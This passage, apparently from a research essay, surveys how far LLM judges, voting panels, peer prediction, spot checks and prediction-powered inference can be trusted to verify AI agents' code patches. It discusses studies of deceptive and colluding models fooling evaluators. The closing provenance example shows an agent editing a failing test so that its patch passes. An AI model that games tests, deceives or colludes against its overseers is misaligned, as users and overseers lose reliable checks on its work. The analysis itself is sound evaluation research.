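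Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, had much more success. Let $J_j$ be 1 if judge $j$ approves an output and 0 if it doesn't. Under conditional independence, the evidence from each judge simply adds up. Their most general model includes a term for each pair of judges:

$$\log \frac{P(\text{correct} \mid J)}{P(\text{wrong} \mid J)} = b_0 + \sum_j a_j J_j + \sum_{j<k} b_{jk} J_j J_k.$$

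If two judges tend to approve the same bad outputs, $b_{jk}$ can be negative, so their joint approval counts for less than the sum of two separate approvals. The model learns these numbers from the votes, without the correct answers. With ten judges, it was 91.2% accurate at deciding whether a passage answered a question, compared with 80.4% for a simple majority vote. For detecting toxic comments, the figures were 79.2% and 69.5%.

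On a third task, checking summaries for factual errors, the model scored 80.1% and the simple majority 56.1%. But ordinary weighted voting scored 73.7%, so most of the gain came from correcting individual judges' biases rather than from modelling their shared errors. Kohli used different datasets from Balasubramanian and colleagues, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement between them comes from the methods. The model also needs many similar items. The researchers fitted it to between 1,000 and 3,000, which a company reviewing patches all day could collect but a user with one patch could not.

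Li and Hai's results fall between the two. They collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on four tasks, one of which was reviewing 357 Python programs, 157 of them with a planted bug. They set the number of approvals required according to how harmful accepting bad work is compared with rejecting good work. On their scale, simple majority voting had an average loss of 60.25. Choosing a better threshold while still treating the models as independent reduced the loss to 52.50, and accounting for correlations between their votes reduced it to 50.77. A user who would suffer much more from a bad patch than from a delay should therefore start by requiring more than a bare majority.

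### Solving the problem instead of judging the answer

The strongest evidence for panels comes from *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026), which uses a different arrangement. Each panel member solves the problem itself without seeing the work under review, and a program checks which answers match.

In the main experiment, the model Qwen3-235B wrote 12 candidate solutions to each problem, and several methods then chose among them. Self-consistency picked the most common answer among the 12. In self-scoring, Qwen3-235B rated each of its own solutions from 0 to 10. For the panel method, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5 each solved the problem once, and the program picked the candidate whose answer matched the most panel answers. The last column shows how often at least one of the 12 candidates was correct, which is the best any method could do.

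| Benchmark | Questions | Self-consistency | Self-scoring | Panel | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 30 | 36.7% | 30.0% | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 30 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 40.0% | 43.3% |
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 500 | 95.2% | 93.2% | 96.6% | 98.6% |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad maths) | 674 | 65.4% | 62.2% | 72.6% | 79.1% |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 198 | 33.3% | 26.3% | 35.9% | 53.0% |
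| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 1,000 | 43.8% | 43.9% | 46.2% | 48.9% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 1,319 | 96.7% | 95.9% | 97.2% | 97.9% |

The panel came first on all seven benchmarks. The 20-point gain on AIME 2024 is only six questions, so the seven-point gain on the 674 OlympiadBench problems is better evidence. On GPQA, the panel's lead over self-consistency was too small to rule out chance. The panel also matched or beat four models trained specifically to check solutions. A panel with stronger members, including Claude Opus 4.8, gave similar results.

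One possible explanation is that the panel members were better at maths than Qwen. Liu tested this by comparing panels of different models with repeated answers from a single model, matching the average accuracy of the members. On AIME 2024 the mixed panels were still 12.5 to 16.7 points more accurate. On AIME 2025 and GPQA the advantage almost disappeared, so the benefit of using different models depends on the task.

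Engineers apply the same idea to code and call it N-version programming. Several teams each write a program from the same specification, and the system uses the output that most of the programs produce. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this with 27 programmers and found that their programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if the failures were independent. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), using the original specification for a missile-defence program. They ran 48 programs on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected under independence. Many of the faulty programs contained the same geometrical mistake. To find the smallest circle around three points, they drew the circle that passes through all three,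 which is sometimes too large.

Voting still helped. A single program failed on an average of 387 inputs, and a majority vote of three failed on 131. That comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of voting, because one very bad program accounts for more than half of all the failures, and almost any two others would outvote it. The share of systems with no failures rose less, from 56% of single programs to 68% of groups of three.

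*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming problems. Majority voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, or 44% of the improvement possible if the programs had failed independently. When one model wrote all the programs, the figure was below 30%. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the wording of the prompt.

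The user could apply this to the invoice bug by giving the bug report to three other models and asking each for its own patch. A program would run all four patched versions on the same invoices and compare the results. This takes more work than asking for three reviews, but the agent's persuasive explanation can't mislead the other models because they never read it.

### When every model gives the same wrong answer

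These panels fail without warning when all the models give the same wrong answer. Liu's formula for the chance of this failure uses four quantities: the number of models $M$, their average accuracy $a$, their error correlation $\rho$, and the shared-mistake rate $s$, which is the probability that a model, when wrong, gives the one wrong answer that other models also tend to give.

Each question has its own level of difficulty, and hard questions make all the models more likely to fail. Liu represents this with a beta distribution, whose spread depends on $k = 1/\rho - 1$. The chance that all $M$ models agree on the same wrong answer is then

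$$s^M \prod_{j=0}^{M-1} \frac{(1-a)k + j}{k + j}.$$

The product is the chance that every model errs, and $s^M$ is the chance that they all make the shared mistake. Take three models with an accuracy of 0.7, an error correlation of 0.4 and a shared-mistake rate of 0.5. Then $k = 1.5$, and the product is

$$\frac{0.45}{1.5} \times \frac{1.45}{2.5} \times \frac{2.45}{3.5} = 0.30 \times 0.58 \times 0.70 = 0.122.$$

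The first model errs 30% of the time. When it does, the question is probably hard, so the second errs 58% of the time, and when both err, the third errs 70% of the time. Multiplying these three rates together and then by $0.5^3$ gives about 1.5%. If the errors were independent, the result would be $0.3^3 \times 0.5^3$, or about 0.3%. Correlation therefore makes a unanimous mistake about four and a half times as likely.

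Wrong answers sometimes cluster around several common mistakes instead of one, so Liu also used a version of the formula with a separate rate for each mistake. Its predictions differed from the measured rate of unanimous errors by 0.9 percentage points on average. It was less accurate on OlympiadBench, where it predicted 2.2% and the actual rate was 4.0%. Using the formula requires a few hundred questions with known answers to measure accuracy and shared mistakes.

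On six GPQA questions, all four models agreed on an answer that was marked wrong. In two cases the answer was right, but the grading program did not recognize its form. The other four were real shared mistakes. In one, every model calculated an energy per mole, the usual unit in chemistry, while the key gave it per gram. Rewarding honest answers would not fix such mistakes, because each model was already giving its best answer.

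Ambiguous requirements are a likely source of shared mistakes in patches. If the bug report doesn't specify which month an invoice dated the 31st belongs to, four models may all make the same natural but wrong assumption and produce patches that agree.

### Why the two studies disagree

Kohli concludes that a panel is hardly better than one judge, while Liu finds that a panel beats the alternatives on every benchmark. The amount of correlation cannot explain the disagreement, because Liu's models had a higher average error correlation (0.47) than Kohli's (0.391).

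The number of possible wrong answers explains more. Reviewers who wrongly approve a bad patch all give the same wrong answer, because there is only one. This makes the shared-mistake rate in Liu's formula 1, which raises the example's chance of a unanimous error from 1.5% to 12.2%. Kohli's judges also had few options, either two or three. On a maths problem, three of five models can give three different wrong answers, so the correct answer can win with two votes. In Liu's data, unanimous errors occurred on 0.4% of MATH-500 problems but on 14.3% of the multiple-choice questions in MMLU-Pro.

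Asking models to solve a problem may also be safer than asking them to judge an answer, because a judge reads the answer and can be misled by it, as GPT-4 was when it graded maths. Neither study tests this directly. Liu compared a panel of solvers with one model that scored its own work, but never had several different models judge the candidate answers. That comparison would show how much of the gain comes from solving and how much from using different models.

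The studies also compare the panel with different baselines. Kohli compares it with its best member. The average judge in the main experiment was right about 67.5% of the time, so using the whole panel would have gained a user 4.5 points over picking one judge at random. Liu compares the panel with one model that answers repeatedly or grades itself, and acknowledges that voting doesn't beat the strongest member when the members differ greatly in ability. In a test on 164 programming problems, the panel's choice was correct 90.9% of the time and the best single model 93.3%.

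To rely on the best model, a user first has to find out which one it is by checking the models against an answer key on similar work. In Kohli's experiments, the best judge was Qwen3-32B on one dataset and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on another. Voting protects a user who hasn't done this check from relying on a poorly chosen model.

### What a unanimous vote is worth

The odds rule can show how much a unanimous vote should change confidence in an answer. It uses the ratio of how often the vote is unanimous when the majority's answer is right to how often it is unanimous when that answer is wrong. The table shows this ratio, calculated from Liu and Kohli's results, and its effect on an answer that would otherwise have a 70% chance of being right.

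| Panel and task | Unanimous when right | Unanimous when wrong | Ratio | 70% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four solvers, MATH-500 | 88% | 9% | 9.7 | 96% |
| Four solvers, GPQA | 27% | 5% | 5.7 | 93% |
| Four solvers, OlympiadBench | 67% | 15% | 4.5 | 91% |
| Nine judges, Kohli's main dataset | 40% | 10% | 3.9 | 90% |
| Four solvers, MMLU-Pro | 74% | 26% | 2.8 | 87% |
| Four programs, HumanEval+ | 94% | 47% | 2.0 | 82% |

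Some of these ratios rest on very few errors. The MATH-500 figure depends on two unanimous mistakes, and the panel was wrong on only 15 HumanEval+ programming problems. On AIME, all 16 unanimous answers across the two years were correct, but with so few answers the error rate could still be up to 17%. Even so, no ratio in the table comes close to what independent voters would produce. Nine independent judges with a ratio of 3 each would multiply the odds by almost 20,000 if they all approved.

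The programming row is closest to the user's situation. Liu counted two programs as agreeing if they produced the same outputs on a shared set of inputs, about 25 per problem. The panel's choice passed the benchmark's tests 90.9% of the time overall and 95.2% of the time when all four programs agreed. Full agreement therefore about doubled the odds of passing. That ratio of about 2 makes it weaker evidence than one approval from the Google judge with edited rubrics, whose ratio was about 3.

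Li and Hai show that unanimous approval can be weaker evidence than a split vote when the judges' errors are more correlated on bad work than on good work. Suppose a user is 70% confident that a patch is correct and asks five judges, who each independently approve 80% of correct patches. One in five incorrect patches contains a subtle flaw that all five judges miss, and each judge independently approves 10% of the other incorrect patches. All five would approve 33% of correct patches and 20% of incorrect ones, so a unanimous vote would raise the user's confidence only to 79%. Exactly four would approve 41% of correct patches and almost no incorrect ones, so a 4–1 vote would make the patch nearly certain to be correct. Real judges are unlikely to fit these assumptions exactly, but the example shows why a user should check how a panel votes on known bad patches before requiring unanimity.

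Disagreement is often more useful than agreement. On HumanEval+, the panel's choice passed the tests in only 9 of the 17 cases where the programs disagreed. At those rates, disagreement would lower the user's confidence from 70% to about 21%. It would also show the user an invoice on which the patched versions give different results, and the user can look up the right one in the billing rules.

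## How much ground truth is needed to make opinions reliable

Liu's formula for a panel needs a few hundred questions with known answers, and finding the best judge takes a similar set. One line of research tries to do without known answers by using peer prediction, which scores an answer by how well it helps predict others' answers. Researchers first developed it to reward people for honest ratings that nobody could check.

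### Scoring answers by what they predict

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply the idea to language models. Several participant models answer the same question. In each round, one participant is the source, whose answer receives a score, and another is the target. A separate model, the expert, estimates how likely the target was to give the answer it actually gave, once without seeing the source's answer and once after reading it. If $A_s$ is the source's answer, $A_t$ is the target's answer and $P$ is the expert's probability, the source scores

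$$\log P(A_t \mid A_s) - \log P(A_t).$$

Suppose the question is what causes the invoice bug. The expert initially gives the target's answer a probability of 10%, then raises it to 30% after reading the source's answer. The source earns $\log 3$, or about 1.1. If the source's answer had misled the expert into lowering the probability to 5%, the source would have lost about 0.7. The participants take turns in both roles, and each one's final score is its average score as a source.

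A source can score well without agreeing with the target. A model that understands the bug can often help the expert predict a weaker model's mistakes, but the weaker model's answer is less help in predicting the stronger one's. Participants also gain nothing by all giving the same stock answer, because the expert would predict that answer without help and the two terms would cancel. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) uses a simpler method that measures how well a model can predict each label in a set from all the others. Giving every item the same label would score very well, so the researchers also require the labels to be logically consistent.

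Qiu and colleagues prove that honest reporting by everyone is an equilibrium, meaning that no participant can raise its expected score by changing its answers while the others stay honest. They also prove that no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher expected score. Their main assumption is that all the participants and experts share the same prior beliefs about how everyone's answers are related. The proof uses the fact that an honest source's expected score equals the mutual information between its answer and the target's, a measure of how much one answer reveals about the other. Distorting an answer or leaving something out can reduce this information but never increase it.

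Models trained on different data are unlikely to share the same beliefs, and the paper calls the assumption of shared beliefs unrealistic. A second theorem instead assumes a large pool of participants and experts whose beliefs are all drawn at random from the same population. Honesty is then an approximate equilibrium, meaning a participant can gain only a little by lying.

"Honest" here means that a model reports what it believes. If all the models misread the bug report in the same way, their honest answers will still predict each other well and earn good scores, so the theorem doesn't protect against correlated errors.

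### What the experiments found

In the main training experiment, Qiu and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then tried to reverse this without correct answers. Four copies of the original model, one of them instructed to deceive, answered questions from a set of about 37,000. The expert was SmolLM-135M, which has 0.135 billion parameters. For each question, the researchers paired a high-scoring answer with a low-scoring one and trained the damaged model to prefer the high-scoring one. This recovered most of the lost accuracy. Training on an ordinary judge's verdicts recovered less, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

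The method also detected deception better than judges when the models under evaluation were much larger than the evaluator. Judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more than 100 times. According to the paper, this is because a strong expert can predict the target's answer by itself, so the source's answer makes little difference. A weak expert has to rely on the source, so a misleading source harms its prediction more and loses more points.

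The results for single questions were less consistent. The researchers ran an honest and a deceptive copy of the same model and counted how often the honest copy scored higher. With a 0.36-billion-parameter expert and 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 participants, the honest copy scored higher on 80% of questions. With a 3-billion-parameter expert and 7-billion-parameter participants, it scored higher on only 44%, which is below the 50% expected by chance.

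Deliberate lies are also easier to detect than honest mistakes, and a user with a patch has to worry about both. The table shows the correlation between each method's scores and whether the answers were correct.

| Parameters of expert or judge | Peer prediction | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.135 billion | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.36 billion | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
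| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

With a 7-billion-parameter expert, answers with higher peer-prediction scores were less likely to be correct. Qiu and colleagues point out that the correlation between a continuous score and a yes-or-no outcome is low even when the score separates the two outcomes perfectly. This explains only part of the result, because scores with a bell-shaped distribution that perfectly separated equal numbers of right and wrong answers would still have a correlation of about 0.8 with correctness. The effect also cannot make a correlation negative.

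Peer prediction scores track accuracy more closely when averaged over whole subjects. The correlation between average score and average accuracy by subject was 0.50 overall and about 0.8 in mathematics and biology, but close to zero in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Peer prediction is therefore more useful for comparing models on technical work than for deciding about one output. Its scores are also only relative, so they can indicate that one agent is better than another but not that a patch has an 80% chance of being correct.

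### Agreeing on something cheap

Alice Gao, James Wright and Kevin Leyton-Brown had raised a more general objection ten years earlier in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016). They consider students who grade each other's essays. Reading an essay carefully takes effort, but anyone can see at a glance how long it is or how many spelling mistakes it has. If the other graders all base their grades on length, a grader who reads carefully will agree with them less often and earn less.

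A small calculation shows how this applies to peer prediction. Suppose half of all patches are correct and two reviewing models are each right 80% of the time, with independent errors. If both report honestly, their verdicts match 68% of the time, and the expected score is about 0.07. If both instead ignore the code and answer "correct" whenever the patch has an even identification number, their verdicts always match. Once the expert has learned this pattern from earlier examples, the expected score is $\log 2$, or about 0.69, about ten times as high.

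This does not contradict Qiu and colleagues' theorem, which compares honest reporting with other strategies that depend only on a participant's own belief about the answer, such as reversing or blurring it. The theorem assumes that participants have no separate source of information, such as the identification number.

Gao and colleagues prove that a better scoring formula cannot solve the problem if the scheme uses only participants' reports and is designed without knowing in advance how their information is distributed. Such a scheme might be able to get participants to report either of two kinds of information. One kind must pay at least as well as the other, and it could be the kind that takes less effort to obtain. The payments would stay the same in that case, because they depend only on the reports, not on which information the designer wanted. Every participant would then prefer to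 report the low-effort information, since careful evaluation takes more work and pays no better.

The shortcut can be less arbitrary than an identification number. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2020), in *Incentivizing Evaluation with Peer Prediction and Limited Access to Ground Truth*, allow it to be somewhat related to quality. They also suggest that students who combine several superficial features could reach similar grades without agreeing on which feature to use. Models that review code could do the same with tidy names and helpful comments, which Wahi's judge rewarded in faulty code.

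Experiments with people have had mixed results. In several studies participants reported truthfully, but in one they settled on answers that carried no information.

### Rewarding agreement with spot checks

Gao and colleagues propose a simpler rule that uses a little ground truth. With probability $p$, a trusted person evaluates the same item, and the reviewer's reward depends on agreement with that person. Otherwise the reviewer receives a fixed payment, whatever the other reviewers say.

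The fixed payment does not affect the reviewer's choice, so only the spot checks matter. Let $c$ be the cost of careful work, $H$ the expected reward at a spot check after careful work, and $L$ the expected reward after using the best shortcut. Careful work pays when $pH - c$ is at least $pL$, so the smallest sufficient probability is

$$p = \frac{c}{H - L}.$$

Suppose a matching verdict earns \$10, and careful review costs the reviewer \$0.60 in effort. A careful reviewer matches the trusted verdict 90% of the time, and a reviewer who uses a shortcut matches it 60% of the time. Then

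$$p = \frac{0.60}{9 - 6} = 0.2,$$

so checking one patch in five is enough. This guarantee is stronger than an equilibrium because careful work is the best choice no matter what the other reviewers do.

In this example, adding peer prediction for the unchecked patches increases the number of spot checks needed, even though it uses extra information. Suppose each unchecked patch pays \$10 if two reviewers agree. Reviewers who all use the same shortcut always agree, while two careful reviewers agree only 82% of the time. The trusted person would have to check half of all patches for careful work by everyone to pay as much as the shared shortcut. Even then, a single reviewer who switched to careful work would lose money, because careful verdicts match the shortcut only 58% of the time. To make switching worthwhile for that reviewer, the trusted person would have to check two-thirds of the patches.

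Gao and colleagues prove that this pattern holds for the peer-prediction schemes in twelve earlier papers, under conditions they consider natural. None of these schemes needs fewer spot checks than the simple rule, which also gives a stronger guarantee. The same researchers used the rule successfully for peer grading in a large university class over three years.

The trusted evaluations can contain random errors, as long as a careful reviewer is more likely to match them than one who judges code by how tidy it looks. If the trusted person also tends to approve tidy but faulty code, the spot checks will reward that shortcut.

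### The dispute over cheap signals

*Spot Check Equivalence* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) argues in reply that this result depends heavily on how Gao and colleagues set up the problem. For example, Gao and colleagues fixed the size of the reward. If a match at a spot check earned \$100 instead of \$10, the example would need checks on only 2% of patches, so the required number of spot checks depends partly on the budget. They also added up payments item by item, whereas paying reviewers by their rank in a tournament usually motivates effort at a lower total cost.

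The most important assumption is that reviewers who make no effort all see exactly the same easily observed signal. Xu and colleagues simulated 50 workers labelling 500 items, with five workers on each item, and assumed instead that workers who make no effort answer at random. Lazy workers then rarely agree, so agreement indicates effort. At moderate effort, paying workers for simple agreement motivated them better than checking 60% of the items against ground truth. When everyone made little effort, peer prediction worked poorly because each worker's score depended on noisy answers from the others.

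The two papers therefore disagree more about what careless reviewers do than about mathematics. Xu and colleagues accept that signals that take little effort to read could still be a very strong objection, since many real tasks have them. They give the example of a person labelling a chatbot's answers, who can judge whether an answer sounds authoritative much more easily than whether it is true.

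Careless language models probably behave more as Gao and colleagues assume than like random noise. Kim and colleagues found that models from different companies often make the same mistakes. Similar training can lead several models to respond to the same superficial features, so they can share a shortcut without secretly agreeing on one.

Qiu and colleagues answer part of this objection. To check whether their method simply rewards answers that resemble the majority's, they repeated the deception tests with equal numbers of honest and deceptive models from several families. Small experts still detected deception better than large ones. The pattern also held for a model that had learned during ordinary training to mislead people, without being told to.

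Collusion between participants remains a problem, which the paper leaves open. In a test with four participants, a 7-billion-parameter expert gave higher scores to the deceptive ones once they made up at least half the group. A 0.36-billion-parameter expert usually still favoured the honest ones, but the results were mixed when three of the four were deceptive. The deceptive participants had instructions to write convincing false answers, not to coordinate on an easy-to-produce signal. The training experiment also used a fixed set of answer pairs, so the models had little chance to discover a shared shortcut by trial and error. Training several models on the score for a long time would test Gao and colleagues' objection much better.

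Even without collusion, someone has to choose the expert. Qiu and colleagues recommend testing several candidates on a small set of tasks with known answers and keeping the best one, so the method still needs some ground truth. The advice is sensible, because a user who picked the 7-billion-parameter expert would have preferred answers that were more often wrong.

### Correcting a judge with a few labels

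A company that can obtain some ground truth can use it to measure how accurate its agent is. Suppose an agent has written 10,000 patches and a judge has approved 90% of them. The judge may be too lenient, so the company picks 200 patches at random and has engineers check each one and label it correct or incorrect.

Prediction-powered inference, a statistical method from 2023, combines the two sets of verdicts. It takes the judge's approval rate on the large set and subtracts the judge's average overstatement on the labelled set. If the judge approves 90% of the outputs but overstates accuracy by 15 percentage points on the labelled sample, the estimate is 75%. In symbols, with $N$ judged outputs and $n$ labelled ones,

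$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \tilde{s}_i \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (\tilde{s}_j - s_j),$$

where $\tilde{s}$ is 1 if the judge approves an output and $s$ is 1 if the output is correct. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, show that this estimate is unbiased for any sample sizes, which means that it is right on average however bad the judge is. A bad judge only makes it less precise.

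The company could also ignore the judge and use the labels alone. Suppose the 200 labelled patches turned out as follows.

| | Correct | Incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge approved | 152 | 32 | 184 |
| Judge rejected | 2 | 14 | 16 |
| Total | 154 | 46 | 200 |

The labels alone give an accuracy of 77%. But the judge approved 92% of the labeled sample and only 90% of all the patches, which suggests the sample happened to be slightly better than average. Prediction-powered inference uses this difference to lower the estimate to 75%.

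The correction reduces the 95% margin of error only from 5.8 points with the labels alone to 5.4 points, even though the judge reviewed 10,000 patches. A tuned version of the method gives the judge less weight when its verdicts are less informative. Here it would apply about 69% of the adjustment, giving an estimate of 75.6% and a margin of 5.2 points.

The result is an average for the agent, so it can't show whether a particular patch is correct, but it can serve as the prior in the odds rule. The same 200 labels provide the other two numbers the rule needs, which are the judge's true-pass rate (152 out of 154, or 99%) and its false-pass rate (32 out of 46, or 70%). If this judge approves a patch with a 75% prior, the patch has about an 81% chance of being correct.

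An older method from medical testing uses these two rates to correct the approval rate directly. If $t$ is the true-pass rate, $f$ is the false-pass rate and $a$ is the share of all outputs that the judge approves, then

$$\theta = \frac{a - f}{t - f}.$$

With these numbers it gives an accuracy of 70%. This estimate differs so much from the others because $t - f$ is only 0.29, so dividing by it more than triples any random error in the approval rate. Chen and colleagues prove that prediction-powered inference is more precise in large samples.

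The older method is better when the labelled outputs are not a random sample, provided the judge's two error rates are the same in the labelled and unlabelled sets. Prediction-powered inference needs a random sample, so if engineers label mostly the patches that look suspicious, its estimate of the judge's average overstatement will be wrong. The older method still works when the share of correct outputs differs between the two sets. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a corrected estimate partly because it can withstand such differences.

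Developers have begun to adapt these methods to more complicated measurements. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) applies the correction to search results, where people label individual documents but the score depends on the whole list. The researchers tested it on a public benchmark and in a trial on a live product.

All of these corrections depend on accurate labels. If the engineers wrongly accept 5% of the patches in the sample, the corrected estimate will be about five points too high, and more verdicts from the judge will not reveal the error.

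### The limit on what a judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, asked how many labels a judge can replace. To derive their limit, suppose that the judge's verdicts are free and unlimited, so that its approval rate over all outputs is known exactly. The tuned estimate starts from the average of the $n$ labels and adjusts it by $\lambda$ times the difference between the judge's overall approval rate and its approval rate in the sample. Its variance is

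$$\frac{1}{n}\left[\operatorname{Var}(s) - 2\lambda \operatorname{Cov}(s,\tilde{s}) + \lambda^2 \operatorname{Var}(\tilde{s})\right].$$

The best choice of $\lambda$ is $\operatorname{Cov}(s,\tilde{s})/\operatorname{Var}(\tilde{s})$. Substituting it gives

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(s)}{n}\,(1 - \rho^2),$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's verdict and the truth. The labels alone would have a variance of $\operatorname{Var}(s)/n$. With unlimited verdicts, the judge therefore makes each label worth

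$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

labels. A correlation of 0.5 makes 100 labels as informative as 133, and a correlation of 0.9 makes them as informative as 526. In the company's sample, the correlation is about 0.45, so its 200 labels are worth about 250.

Dorner and colleagues prove that no other unbiased method can do better when the verdicts are yes or no and the labelled outputs are a random sample. They also prove that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, $\rho^2$ is at most one half. Even unlimited verdicts from such a judge can at most double the value of the labels.

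Suppose an agent writes 100 patches, 10 of them wrong, and a judge makes at least 10 mistakes in reviewing them. Each mistake is either approving a wrong patch or rejecting a correct one. If the judge approved all 10 wrong patches, that alone would make 10 mistakes, so for each one it catches instead, it must reject at least one correct patch. At least half of its rejections are therefore false alarms. In the best case, it catches all 10 wrong patches and rejects 10 correct ones. Its squared correlation with the truth is then 0.44, and each ground-truth label used with the judge's opinions is worth 1.8 labels used alone.

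The same calculation shows that a judge no more accurate than the agent can make each ground-truth label worth at most twice the agent's accuracy, measured in labels used without a judge. The agent in the running example is right 70% of the time, so the limit is 1.4 labels.

The savings were often smaller in practice. Dorner and colleagues calculated the best possible saving for several judges on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and for GPT-4 on the chatbot comparisons that Zheng and colleagues had collected. The saving stayed below a factor of two except when leading models judged the far weaker Llama-2-7B. Using a judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts raised the saving a little. With Llama-3.1-405B as the judge, it then slightly exceeded a factor of two for a model five points less accurate than the judge, but remained below two for the stronger Claude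 3.5.

The limit applies only to unbiased methods, so a method that accepts some bias could do better. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) uses the labels to set plausible ranges for the judge's two error rates, then rules out estimates that would require rates outside them. This reduced the average squared error by up to about 9%. Treating outputs separately according to the judge's confidence reduced it by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative. The improvement was largest when there were few labels, which is when a company most needs it, but the method still needs some labels.

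### High agreement and wrong rankings

Many developers want to know only which of two agents is better. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge can reverse this ranking even if it usually agrees with the truth.

Suppose a judge answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. Two agents also get those 80 right. On the other 20, agent A gets 15 right and agent B gets 5 right, so their true scores are 95 and 85. The judge marks an agent's answer correct when it matches the judge's own. Agent A matches the judge on the 80 and on 5 shared mistakes, for a score of 85. Agent B matches the judge on the 80 and on 15 shared mistakes, for a score of 95. The judge scores the worse agent higher because that agent shares more of the judge's mistakes.

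The researchers found a similar effect on MMLU. They created a series of increasingly accurate artificial models by correcting more and more of the mistakes in one Claude model's answers. GPT-4, which was 84% accurate on the test, ranked these models in reverse order of accuracy. When Llama-3-70B, which was 79% accurate, judged the ten best real models on the HELM leaderboard, the ranking was heavily distorted but not completely reversed.

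A judge that agrees with the truth a fraction $r$ of the time can overstate or understate an agent's accuracy by as much as $1 - r$. Because it can overstate one agent and understate another, it is guaranteed to rank them correctly only if their true accuracies differ by more than $2(1-r)$. At 85% agreement, the gap must exceed 30 percentage points. To guarantee the right order for two agents that are two points apart, the judge would need more than 99% agreement on each. These are worst cases, and a judge with the same bias for every agent would rank them all correctly. But checking that the bias is the same requires labels for each agent, so a company cannot reuse a correction measured for one agent on another.

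A judge can agree with the truth most of the time without reducing the number of labels needed. Suppose an agent is right 90% of the time, and a judge approves 90% of its patches at random. The judge will agree with the truth 82% of the time and, on average, estimate the agent's accuracy correctly. But its verdicts are uncorrelated with the truth, so they add no information to the labels. A company should therefore report a judge's true-pass and false-pass rates instead of its agreement alone.

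### When a judge can save more

A judge that is much more accurate than the agent can exceed the twofold limit. Dorner and colleagues show that if the judge makes only a fraction $\varepsilon$ as many mistakes as the agent, each ground-truth label can be worth up to $2/\varepsilon$ labels used without the judge. A judge that makes one-fifth as many mistakes could make each label worth up to ten.

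This can happen when a company uses a leading model to evaluate a cheaper one, or when checking the work is much easier than doing it. The table applies the formula to checks from earlier sections and to an agent that is right 70% of the time. The last column gives the number of labels needed to measure the agent's accuracy to within five points if the check can be used without limit.

| Check | Squared correlation | Value of each label | Labels needed |
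|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 0 | 1 | 323 |
| Typical judge in the Singapore study | 0.10 | 1.1 | 290 |
| Strictest Verilog judge | 0.14 | 1.2 | 277 |
| Google judge with edited rubrics | 0.42 | 1.7 | 186 |
| Test suite with 98% and 2% pass rates | 0.91 | 10.9 | 30 |

The Google judge would be right about 86% of the time on this agent's patches, well above the agent's own 70%, but it would not double the value of the labels. Only the test suite makes a large difference. The figure of 30 is somewhat optimistic, because a sample that small might include none of the test suite's mistakes, and the company would then underestimate how often the suite is wrong.

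A company can also get more from its labels by dividing the patches into groups, such as display bugs and concurrency bugs, and labelling more patches where the judge is less reliable. Dorner and colleagues tested a version of this and found that the judge still rarely more than doubled the value of the labels when it evaluated leading models.

The same labels can both measure an agent and discourage careless reviewing. If a company reviews 4,000 patches a month and has engineers check a random 5%, it gets 200 labels for correcting the judge's approval rate. It can also use those labels to reward the reviewer. In the earlier example, checking 5% would be enough if each match paid \$40 instead of \$10. The company should choose the patches at random after the reviewer has submitted its verdicts. A reviewer that can predict which patches the engineers will check has a reason to be careful only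 with those, and its accuracy on them would be a poor guide to its accuracy on the other 95%.

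## Provenance records

The user also has the signed log of the agent's work. The log is useful because it shows which other evidence applies to this patch and where to look if something is wrong. Unlike a test or a review, it contains no verdict on the patch.

### What a record contains

For the invoice bug, the agent's provenance record might contain these entries.

| Part of the record | Entry for the patch |
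|---|---|
| Inputs | The bug report and the version of the program the agent started from |
| Sources | The billing rules, with the date the agent opened them |
| Tool calls and results | 1. Read the report. 2. Edit the invoice code. 3. Run the tests (one failure). 4. Edit a test file. 5. Run the tests again (no failures) |
| Model and software | Model name, version and settings, and the version of the test runner |
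| Times | Start and end of each step |
| Responsible party | The agent, the account it ran under and the person who assigned the task |

Step 4 should worry the user because an agent that edits a failing test can make almost any patch pass. The final test report alone would not have shown the edit.

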